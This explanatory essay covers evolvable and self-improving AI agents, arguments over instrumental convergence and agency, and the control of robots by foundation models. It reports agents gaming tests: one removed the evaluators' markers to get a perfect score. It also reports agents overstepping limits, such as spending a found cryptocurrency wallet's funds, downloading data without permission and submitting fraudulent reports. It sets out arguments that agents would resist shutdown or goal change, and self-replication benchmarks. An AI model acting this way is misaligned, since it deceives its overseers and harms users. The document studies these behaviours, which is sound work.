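An agent can also change its harness without changing its weights. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most practical software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

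The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well or have few offspring. The agent examines records of its failures and edits its own code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that does little at first may help a later descendant.

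Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to generate several solutions and choose among them. The foundation model stayed the same, so the gains came from making better use of its abilities. This suggests a limit to how much changes to the harness alone could improve the agents.

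Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the selection pressures come from human designers, because scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, tests that people chose, largely determine which agents have offspring. Hintze adds that in systems of this kind the language model produces the mutations but does not itself reproduce.

One side experiment showed how such tests can fail. The researchers asked agents to stop inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent removed the markers that the researchers' program used to detect invented results, so it received a perfect score without solving the problem.

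Later systems can change more of their parts. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, an agent that revises its instructions, skills, memory and helper agents during a run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the model's weights, without restarting the task. Hintze cites other projects in which language models write their own training data, or researchers merge and mutate the weights of populations of models. He knows of none in which a collection of training text is inherited, mutated and selected, as his untested route would require.

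Rana and Singh propose five tests of whether a system can evolve. It must create new instances by itself, preserve changes, produce variation, face selection, and have access to an outside environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly preserves changes, produces variation and faces selection. However, its new agents come from a program that researchers run on their own computers, inside a sandbox.

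### Selection without a breeder

Programs can start copying themselves without being designed to. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with short strings of random code. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the strings again. Programs that copied themselves onto their neighbours often emerged and took over the soup, although the researchers had not set a goal or rewarded any behaviour.

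Self-copying programs can evolve to exploit one another, as they did in Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. The programs competed for memory and processor time. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how some evolved into parasites that lacked the copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Their hosts then evolved resistance, and further parasites exploited the first ones. None of this required intelligence, but it all happened in simulated worlds that people had built and kept separate from other software.

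### The dispute over evolvable AI

Evolvable AI means AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation, so that selection can act on them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks introduced the idea to the debate on AI risk in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which likens advanced AI agents to an invasive species. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied with *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which argues that developers are domesticating AI, much as farmers domesticated animals, and that selection by people need not favour selfish traits. They agreed that AIs which "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

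In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, and that several lines of AI research are moving in that direction.

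Müller and colleagues pointed to models with openly available weights, which many hobbyists, companies and criminals can copy and modify. Boudry replied that AI is still in the hands of breeders. He compared this to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs for their own purposes without a central programme. A criminal who selects a model for its skill at fraud may do great harm, but the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

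Boudry has the stronger argument about present AI. In Hintze's experiments and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people provided the computers and set the rules for which programs survived. Having many breeders makes AI harder to regulate, but it does not create an ecosystem in which programs reproduce without anyone selecting them.

Müller and colleagues make a better case than Boudry on whether breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. That ability could help a system deceive people and evade restrictions, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose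 moves on a board, whereas a coding agent can run commands, and the coding agent that removed its evaluators' markers did so inside a breeding programme.

In their July answer, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in every 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, while a million uses after release would produce about 100 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers will probably have to rely on behaviour and that this carries some risk. He notes that dog breeders did the same for millennia. However, a rare failure in dog breeding does much less harm than a catastrophic failure in an AI system.

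The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that models only imitate deceptive text and have no interests of their own, because fooling people after release has no effect on a model's future copies. He may be right that models have no interests, but a false report can mislead an evaluator either way. Whether selection has shaped systems to protect themselves is a separate question from whether they might do so as a step towards other goals.

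Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This dispute is about how to act under uncertainty and gives no evidence of how close the ecosystem scenario is. The two sides' positions are similar in practice, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

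They also agree that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. Any incomplete attempt to remove it would leave behind the variants best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Hintze's work adds that this can happen only if the survivors differ from the rest in some way that their copies inherit. Agents that preserved successful changes to their code or memory could become more resistant in this way. A population with identical weights and harnesses might survive by luck, but it would not become more resistant.

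Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites need their hosts, so this comparison is reassuring only while AI systems depend on people for electricity and hardware.

### Obtaining computers and keeping them

How close the ecosystem scenario is depends partly on whether agents can establish copies of themselves without help. Müller and colleagues point out that, in tests, AI systems have already copied themselves to other machines. To survive outside human control, a copy would also need to obtain computing power, keep it by paying or other means, and recover from faults and attempts to shut it down.

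*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of such groups fell to 9. Models could start up rented computers when they had access to an account, but they struggled to pass the identity checks some providers require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

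These results date from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the specific failures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The method is also limited, even with newer models, because passing separate tasks is easier than completing the whole chain, where a single failure can end the attempt.

A program that copies itself would need money, among other things, to keep its copies running. Hintze estimates that renting an H200 card for two days costs $100 to $200. At that price, running one copy on a single card for a year would cost roughly $18,000 to $37,000, and the largest models require many cards. Hintze also argues that current models use so much computing power that covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

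A copy that paid its bills would still depend on people to power, cool and repair the computers it ran on. The Brighter Side of News reports that the April paper lists self-maintenance as an unresolved threshold, because people still do the maintenance.

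## Where a machine's goals come from

The models wrote self-copying programs because Hintze asked for them in his prompt. An ability to spread, or to pay for a computer, has no effect until something leads a program to use it. In engineering, a machine has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that bring some outcome closer and adjusts them when something gets in the way. A thermostat has a goal in this minimal sense. Some biologists reject the definition because it doesn't require wishes or feelings.

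### From an instruction to a subgoal

What a machine pursues can come from four places:

- an instruction, in which a person asks for one result;
- a standing role, in which a person hands over a continuing responsibility and the machine works out what it requires each day;
- subgoals, which the machine derives as steps towards a result;
- dispositions left by training, which are tendencies in a model's weights that nobody need have intended.

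Suppose the owner of a household robot asks for porridge for two at eight the next morning. The robot's model works out that it needs oats, milk, a clean pan and enough battery charge. It checks the cupboard and finds no oats, so getting some becomes a new subgoal. It could ask the owner, order from the usual shop, or open a neighbour's grocery parcel in the hallway.

Suppose an owner asks a robot for porridge, and the robot cleans a pan, orders oats and takes a neighbour's parcel. The request implies cleaning the pan. The owner never mentioned shopping but has bought oats from the same shop for years, so ordering from there probably still counts as following directions. Nothing the owner said or did suggests taking the parcel, so human direction ends at that step, even though the robot is still working towards the owner's porridge.

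If the owner had put the robot in charge of breakfasts, the robot would also have chosen to make porridge. It would then have autonomy in choosing tasks, but the aim of feeding the household would still come from the owner.

Training affects which of the three options the robot picks. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring program grades the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring program checks only whether breakfast arrived on time, a robot that takes the parcel gets the same score as one that asks the owner. After enough training of this kind, the robot could tend to take whatever is within reach, although nobody set that as a goal.

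### Staying switched on as a subgoal

The charged battery is a harmless example of a subgoal that worries many AI safety researchers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play once it is switched off, so by its own scoring almost any action that keeps it running is better than letting a person unplug it. He expected such a robot to also copy itself onto other machines and take resources, unless its designers were very careful.

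The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument a more cautious form and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Applied to survival, it runs as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal, one it does not pursue for the sake of anything else, and the goal extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still around to work on it.
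3. An agent that is good at reasoning about means and ends will recognise this.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to stay in operation, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival.

A reason to stay on can still be outweighed. If an agent cares only about achieving its goal, preventing a switch-off is worthwhile when

P(success if on) − P(success if off) > c,

where c is the amount by which the attempt to prevent it would itself reduce the chance of success.

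If the owner reaches for the robot's switch at ten to eight, the robot's reason to resist depends on how much switching it off would lower the chance of breakfast. If the robot has a 95% chance of serving breakfast when left on, and nobody else will cook, the chance falls by 95 percentage points. If the owner plans to cook instead and succeeds nine times in ten, it falls by only 5 points, and a struggle over the switch could easily lower it by more than that. The wording of the goal also matters. If the goal were for the robot itself to cook, the owner's porridge would not count and the difference would again be 95 points. If the goal were to do as the owner asks, resisting would defeat it.

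If a second robot is ready to take over and would work to the same standard, the gap is zero. Bostrom makes a similar point about software, which can switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so the survival of any particular copy may not matter. He expects such agents to protect their goals instead. If someone changes an agent's final goal, the agent will stop working towards the old one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a new goal to make its promises believable, or drop part of a goal that takes too much space to store.

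The same reasoning applies to resources, because energy, materials and computing power help with almost any project. Even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might not limit how much an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that finishes the paperclips and then uses more and more resources to check its count, as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action would serve its goal better. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources or that faces equally powerful rivals.

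All this assumes an agent whose choices are consistent. Omohundro supports the assumption with the expected utility theorem from economics, under which an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising a single consistent score. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel and never ending up better off. He concludes that self-improving systems will remove such flaws from themselves. Bostrom is less sure that an agent would correct a related flaw, inconsistent estimates of probability. A clever bookmaker could take money from an agent with such estimates, but an agent that never bets loses little by keeping them.

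Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so he warns against guessing what a superintelligent machine would want. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom is much less cautious about predicting the means it would use. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of possible goals, and the goals that training produces may not be typical of that range.

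Designers might also deliberately give a machine the goal of survival. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives examples such as long space missions and power grid management, where a system would have to look after itself for years. Yamakawa developed the list in conversation with ChatGPT, so it gives no indication of how likely any of these possibilities is.

### Why chess computers don't resist

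Boudry finds the argument from instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance does not come with intelligence, so either someone has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it. As evidence, he again cites the chess computers he uses against Müller and colleagues.

Chess programs show that skill alone isn't enough to make a machine protect itself. But a chess program doesn't meet the second and third steps of Bostrom's argument, because its calculations cover only the game. Omohundro's robot differs because it can predict what follows from being unplugged and act to prevent it. The history of chess computers is therefore poor evidence about agents that plan in the wider world. Boudry's two routes to self-preservation, programming and breeding, also leave out the one that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.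 A breakfast robot can come to value electricity without either, if it can work out that it needs a charged battery to make porridge.

Boudry attributes apparent scheming by language models to imitation of deceptive text. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who observes that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. This is a serious problem for any experiment that tells a model that someone is about to shut it down and then records its reply. Agents that misbehave during ordinary work, without such a scenario, are better evidence.

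### Agents that exceeded their instructions

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue of such cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. By June 2026, it listed 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its intended scope and did something to avoid detection, and in five its efforts could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

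The catalogue shows that such incidents happen, but not how often. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked out the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's, and most of those incidents probably occurred during real use. Two companies, or possibly one, shared the remaining two anonymously. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

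OpenAI publishes its own list of incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had 19 cases by 16 October 2026, the earliest from January and most from May or June. All involved misalignment, meaning that a model failed to follow instructions or did something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model assigned to assess other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

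One case closely resembles the example of the neighbour's oats. During a test in June, an agent came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. Forlini reports that the agent raised the question of permission in its written reasoning, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned". The testers had set the task, but nobody had told the agent to make the payment. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

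OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a larger incident in July, agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", adopted goals from one another, and sometimes left their assigned tasks to gather generally useful things such as access and information. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources. It is weaker support for their prediction about survival, because an agent can collect useful things without doing anything to stay switched on. It also complicates the four sources of goals, since one agent's subgoal can reach another as an instruction.

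Boudry's explanation fits these cases less well than staged experiments. Nobody had invented the wallet for a story about a rogue AI, and the money moved regardless of what the agent's reasoning imitated.

Training is a more likely cause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that earlier training probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that fails to detect a cheat gives the usual reward and makes further cheating more likely. In the hospital-data case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses wrong and others right. Boudry argues that misbehaviour instead harms a model's prospects, since developers retrain against it. But developers can retrain only against the misbehaviour they find, and OpenAI did not learn of three of the four cases it published in October until two or three months after they happened.

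### The view that agency requires a self

Some biologists and philosophers would deny that any of these agents had a goal. They ask who benefits from success, which the engineering definition leaves out. Making breakfast benefits the household but leaves the robot no better or worse off. Ashby's argument raised a related problem, since it implied that a machine cannot improve unless some standard of good and bad already exists.

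In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a theory of life that provides a standard for what is good or bad for an organism. They called living things autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell lasts only as long as it keeps making its own parts, so sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not an observer judges them so.

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, drew on this tradition to set three conditions for being an agent:

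- Individuality: the system creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings, so that an observer does not have to draw it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system, and not just its surroundings, regulates how the two affect each other.
- Normativity: it does so according to norms that its own organisation generates.

They tested the conditions on a range of cases, including these four.

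| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming by chemical cues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is acting as an agent. The tremor comes from the person's own body but serves no norm, and the warmth serves the kitten's needs but its mother provides it.

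The second condition is harder to pin down than it looks, because a system and its surroundings always affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues describe that mutual influence with a symmetrical pair of equations, one for the state of the system, S, and one for the state of the environment. They then add a third:

Δp = H_T(S)

Here p stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact, and the equation means that the system's own state changes those conditions for a time T. For example, once a diver has jumped off a cliff, gravity controls her fall just as it would if she had slipped. The dive is still an action, because her muscles changed her situation from standing to falling.

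Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the three conditions to large language models:

1. Engineers and training data produce a language model. Its own activity does not produce it, and does not even alter its weights while it runs, so it fails on individuality.
2. It does not generate its own norms or goals, so it fails on normativity.
3. It responds to a prompt and does not start or sustain the exchange by itself, so it partly fails on asymmetry.

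They conclude that such a model is a "library-that-talks". They also consider the memory, planning and tools that a harness can add, and compare a model that depends on stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself instructions.

The third step is now much weaker, because an agent in a loop can prompt itself through a long series of actions, and its notes let earlier actions shape later ones. The other two steps still hold. An agent that rewrites its harness produces part of itself, but not the processor it runs on. The agent that made the payment was pursuing success as its testers had defined it.

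Not everyone accepts the conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a rival tradition that equates the mind with information processing, and under that view language models can easily count as agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls these models "agency without intelligence". Much of this disagreement is about what should be called an agent, and both sides could expect the same behaviour from the same machine.

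The three conditions also do not limit agency to living things. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that they do not mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues state that the kind of organisation they describe is "not restricted to living organisms". Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, does trace agency from the self-maintaining organisation of the first protocells up to human beings, but a machine could also qualify if it produced and maintained itself.

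### Can an algorithm find a new use for a screwdriver?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a claim about ability as well as definition in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their argument is roughly this:

1. The possible uses of an object depend on who is using it, for what purpose and alongside what else, so nobody can list them all in advance.
2. An algorithm works within a set of possibilities that somebody has defined beforehand.
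3. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a use that lies outside that set.
4. Organisms discover new uses all the time, so no algorithm can match their general intelligence.

A screwdriver, for instance, can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or hold up a seedling. The first step is convincing. The second is true of a robot that chooses from a fixed set of skills, but much less clearly true of a language model. Its designers fix a vocabulary of tokens in advance, but strings of tokens can describe uses that nobody has listed. An agent can also write a new program when it has no suitable tool. In the wallet case, the testers had not listed a stranger's money among the available means.

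The strings that can be built from a model's vocabulary include a description of every use a person could put into words. Even if that set counts as predefined, as a defender could argue, being confined to it is hardly a limitation, at least for uses that someone can describe. The argument may have more force for skills that depend on touch and are hard to put into words.

Jaeger developed the case further in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), which contrasts organisms with algorithms in three respects. Organisms make themselves and so can set their own goals, whereas algorithms get their targets from outside. Organisms have no separation between software and hardware. They also live in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, whereas algorithms work in a "small world" where every problem is well defined. Jaeger concludes that AI systems imitate agency without having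 it, and that true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge from present methods.

The first two contrasts describe current systems accurately. The third does not fit them well, because people now give agents problems at least as ill-defined as "sort out breakfast". Mimicry can also have real consequences, because an agent that only imitates a decision to spend someone's money still spends it, and a robot arm that follows a borrowed goal can still injure a person. Jaeger's argument counts against machines with purposes of their own, but it does not rule out behaviour that is undirected and harmful.

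### Giving a machine needs

If having goals of one's own depends on having something to lose, engineers might try to build machines with something to lose. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its essential variables within a safe range. The two researchers suggested making robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect threats to its body and regulate itself in response. Keeping its body intact would give the robot a source of motivation, and perhaps something equivalent to feeling. The paper does not report on a working robot.

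Proteus already regulates one internal condition, its battery charge, by returning to its dock to recharge. However, Amazon's engineers decided what counts as a low battery, and a flat battery does the robot no lasting harm. A robot whose soft skin would split if it overheated would be more like an animal, because its safe temperature range would depend on what it was made of. People would have chosen those materials, but evolution set the safe ranges for animals, and people still regard an animal's needs as its own.

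A robot built to preserve itself might partly meet the normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues, but it would not meet their individuality condition until it could also renew its own body. It would also be riskier than a robot pursuing a goal people gave it. A robot told to make breakfast has no reason to resist being switched off if someone else will cook just as well, but a robot built to preserve itself would still have a reason to resist.

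### Whether a machine needs goals of its own

A machine can act without direction even if it has no goals of its own. If the household moves away but leaves the breakfast robot plugged in, and deliveries keep arriving, the robot's role still gives it tasks every morning although nobody is directing it. Likewise, a system whose ongoing role is to keep a power station running could work out that the station needs repairs and spare parts without any concern for itself. Whether it could make the repairs and get the parts would depend on its hardware and skill. Direction can also lapse while people are present, as it did when the agent spent money that its testers had not given it.

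A machine's own goals would matter more as circumstances changed. An abandoned porridge-making robot would keep making porridge for nobody, because its role would give it no reason to stop. Bacteria that swim the wrong way tend to die, which gives them a standard that the robot lacks. Machines could acquire a similar standard if selection acted on their copies, or if designers gave them needs. A machine could also come to treat its own upkeep as important because a long-term goal from its owners required it. This would take only a lasting goal and an agent that can plan far enough ahead, not a new kind of machine.

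## How an AI model controls a robot

When a robot makes breakfast, its foundation model outputs text, such as an instruction to pick up the oats, but the motors that move its gripper need new commands many times a second. Several programs, each running at its own speed, turn the text into those commands.

### Three layers

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides the work of control into three layers:

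- The planning layer is a foundation model with its harness. It interprets the request, chooses the next step and checks the result. The most capable general models take from several seconds to tens of seconds over each decision.
- Skills carry out single steps, such as grasping a cup or walking to a table. Many are robot policies, which update their commands about 5 to 200 times a second. Others find objects in an image or plan a path for the arm, and run only when the planning layer calls them.
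- Control loops run about 50 to 1,000 times a second. They correct the motors when a joint strays from its intended position, keep a legged robot upright, and enforce the body's limits.

A robot needs fast control layers because some physical events require a response sooner than the planning layer can give one. When an object slips, a person's grip starts to tighten after about 74 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, took 18.56 seconds per call in one test in which it issued movements itself. A control loop running 50 times a second makes 928 corrections in that time, and a toppling robot would hit the floor within roughly a second. A separate event monitor can also stop or slow the robot under fixed rules without waiting for the planning layer, for instance when a person steps into the robot's path.

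Each layer is a job, and one network may do two of these jobs. Some layers depend more on the robot's body than others. A plan to look in the drawer before the cupboard may suit many robots, but a control loop has to match a particular robot's weight and motors.

### Three routes to the body

The planning layer can call a skill, send a movement target or write a program. One robot may use all three in a single job.

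*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) describes Pigey, a system in which a general model breaks a request into short steps. The model hands each step either to a program that plans grasps by geometry or to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction in words into robot movements. When someone asked Pigey to put a doll in a basket and no doll was in view, it inferred that the doll was under a box, moved the box and found the doll.

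Galanti and colleagues tested Pigey on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the objects, positions and goals in a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The success rate was 12.8% for π0.5 alone and 53.3% for Pigey, with no further training. Better planning may not explain the whole gain, because in simulation Pigey could also use conventional controllers for grasping and placing.

The model can send a target, which is either a position for the gripper or an angle for each joint. Other software works out how the joints should move, and the control loops carry out the motion. This works even when no suitable skill exists, but the model cannot correct a movement until its next turn.

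A program can react sooner, because it reads the sensors and adjusts the robot while the model waits. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a terminal on the robot's computer, with access to ROS 2, the standard software for accessing a robot's sensors and motors. They added documentation and a few basic tools, but no ready-made grasping skill. Running the model Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench, a set of seven simulated tasks such as stacking and wiping, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts. In about half of all its episodes, the agent wrote programs that adjusted or stopped a movement in response to sensor readings. It completed only 28.1% of unfamiliar kitchen tasks with several parts.

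A library of ready-made skills can help a weak model control a robot but make a strong one less successful. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports a test on 100 LIBERO-PRO tasks in which one group of agents could act only through such skills. This restriction raised the success rate of GPT-5.6-Sol, an older OpenAI model, from 11% to 63%, but lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%. When Astra could choose whether to use, change or ignore each skill, its success rate was 85%.

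### Following the red cup

The earlier example of a robot fetching a red cup shows how the layers fit together. With checks like Pigey's, they might share the work as follows:

1. A vision program finds the cup on a shelf, and the harness records its position.
2. The model calls the grasping skill. The harness confirms that the request uses the right units and lies within the robot's limits.
3. The skill plans a path and sends positions to the control loops, which drive the arm.
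4. The gripper closes and the skill reports success, but the wrist camera and a sensor that measures the gap between the fingers both show an empty gripper. The harness records a failure.
5. The model calls for a different grasp. If that also misses, the model switches to another skill.
6. Once the sensor and the camera agree that the gripper holds the cup, the robot carries it to the table. The control loops maintain its balance and grip on the way.
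7. The robot lets go, and the model checks that the cup is standing on the table.

The grasp planner inside Pigey originally treated picking up and putting down as one plan, so after a missed grasp the robot would have carried on to the table with nothing to put down. Galanti and colleagues split the plan in two so that the robot has to confirm its grip before it moves on.

If the person calls out "Not the red cup, the blue one" during the grasp, the harness has to cancel the movement and wait for the arm to stop before sending a conflicting command, because the arm can still be moving after the cancellation is accepted. If a command times out without confirmation, the arm may still have finished the movement, so repeating a pouring command could fill the same cup twice.

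### How images and words become movement

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is a successor to the π0.5 policy that Pigey uses. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion weights. Most of them come from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text. Another 860 million make up the "action expert", the part that produces movements.

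The model works in a repeating cycle:

1. It takes in up to four camera views, with several earlier frames from each, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It also takes in a prompt, which might name the task as "peel vegetables" and the current step as "pick up the peeler". The prompt can include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. The action expert starts with random numbers and, in five rounds of refinement, turns them into 50 movement commands that fit the images and the prompt.
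4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model computes the next batch from newer images before they run out.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a batch of 50 covers one second of movement. The robot uses the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it. Computing a batch takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. Training included simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds to keep the transitions between batches smooth.

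Starting from random numbers helps when a task has several good solutions. If half of the training examples move a hand to the left of a mug and half to the right, a model that learned the average would steer into the mug. A model that starts from random numbers can settle on either side.

Training adjusts the weights, θ, to maximise the average of

log π_θ(a | o, C),

where a is a recorded sequence of movements, o is what the robot had recently observed, and C is the prompt. In other words, the model learns to assign a high probability to the movements that followed in the recording. The action expert's own training uses an approximation to this quantity.

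The recordings include people demonstrating tasks by controlling a robot remotely, earlier models attempting the tasks, and videos of people using their own hands. Some attempts are clumsy or fail, and a model that imitated everything equally would learn the mistakes too. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. In a laundry-folding test, models trained with these labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added to the training data, while models trained without the labels could get worse.

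A separate image model generates pictures of the scene a few seconds into the future. These pictures were critical in a test where the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data only included examples of moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

To test whether a skill could transfer to a different robot, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. These are longer and heavier than the arms in its folding data, and its training data included no recordings of them folding laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert teleoperators, who had never folded shirts with these arms either, made three attempts each and succeeded in 80.6%. The experts had no time to practise, so the comparison is with people's first tries.

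Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes "the first signs of compositional generalization", the ability to combine known skills to do something new. The model's success rate often exceeded 90% on tasks in its training data, but fell to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, because the training data is so large, it is hard to establish which tasks are really new to the model.

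π0.7 still needed a person to teach it longer jobs. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could load the fryer when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the spoken instructions from these sessions to train a planning model, which instructed π0.7 in the person's place. Across five tasks, the two models together did about as well as π0.7 with a human coach. A robot of this kind can therefore carry out a long job alone once someone has taught it that job.

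In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that runs its latest models on remote computers. A robot that relied on such a service would stop receiving new movement commands if the connection failed.

### Broad tests and narrow ones

RobotWorld, introduced in *Use Across Diverse Tasks and Embodiments* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is the broadest test of general models controlling robots. Its 84 simulated tasks range from inserting a charger to parking a car and flying a drone. Each of five models attempted every task once in late September and early October 2026, and programs checked the results. The simulation paused while a model computed its response.

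| Model | Fixed arms and hands (38 tasks) | Mobile robots with arms (20) | Walking and balance (11) | Driving (11) | Flying (4) | All (84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 16 (19.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 (15.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 (2.4%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (1.2%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.2%) |

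None of the five models solved any of the 63 tasks. A robot often reached the position the model had specified but lost the object on the way. In other cases the model repeated an action that was having no effect, corrected a mistake too late, or reported an unfinished task as complete.

Astra scored zero in walking and balance, but Yang and colleagues had switched off the option of writing programs that respond at every control step, and balance depends on that kind of rapid correction. The result shows that Astra could not keep a body stable by sending it separate bursts of commands, but it is little evidence of how Astra would perform with a good walking skill. Some of the 63 tasks may also be impossible with the controls provided, since the researchers did not have a known solution for every one.

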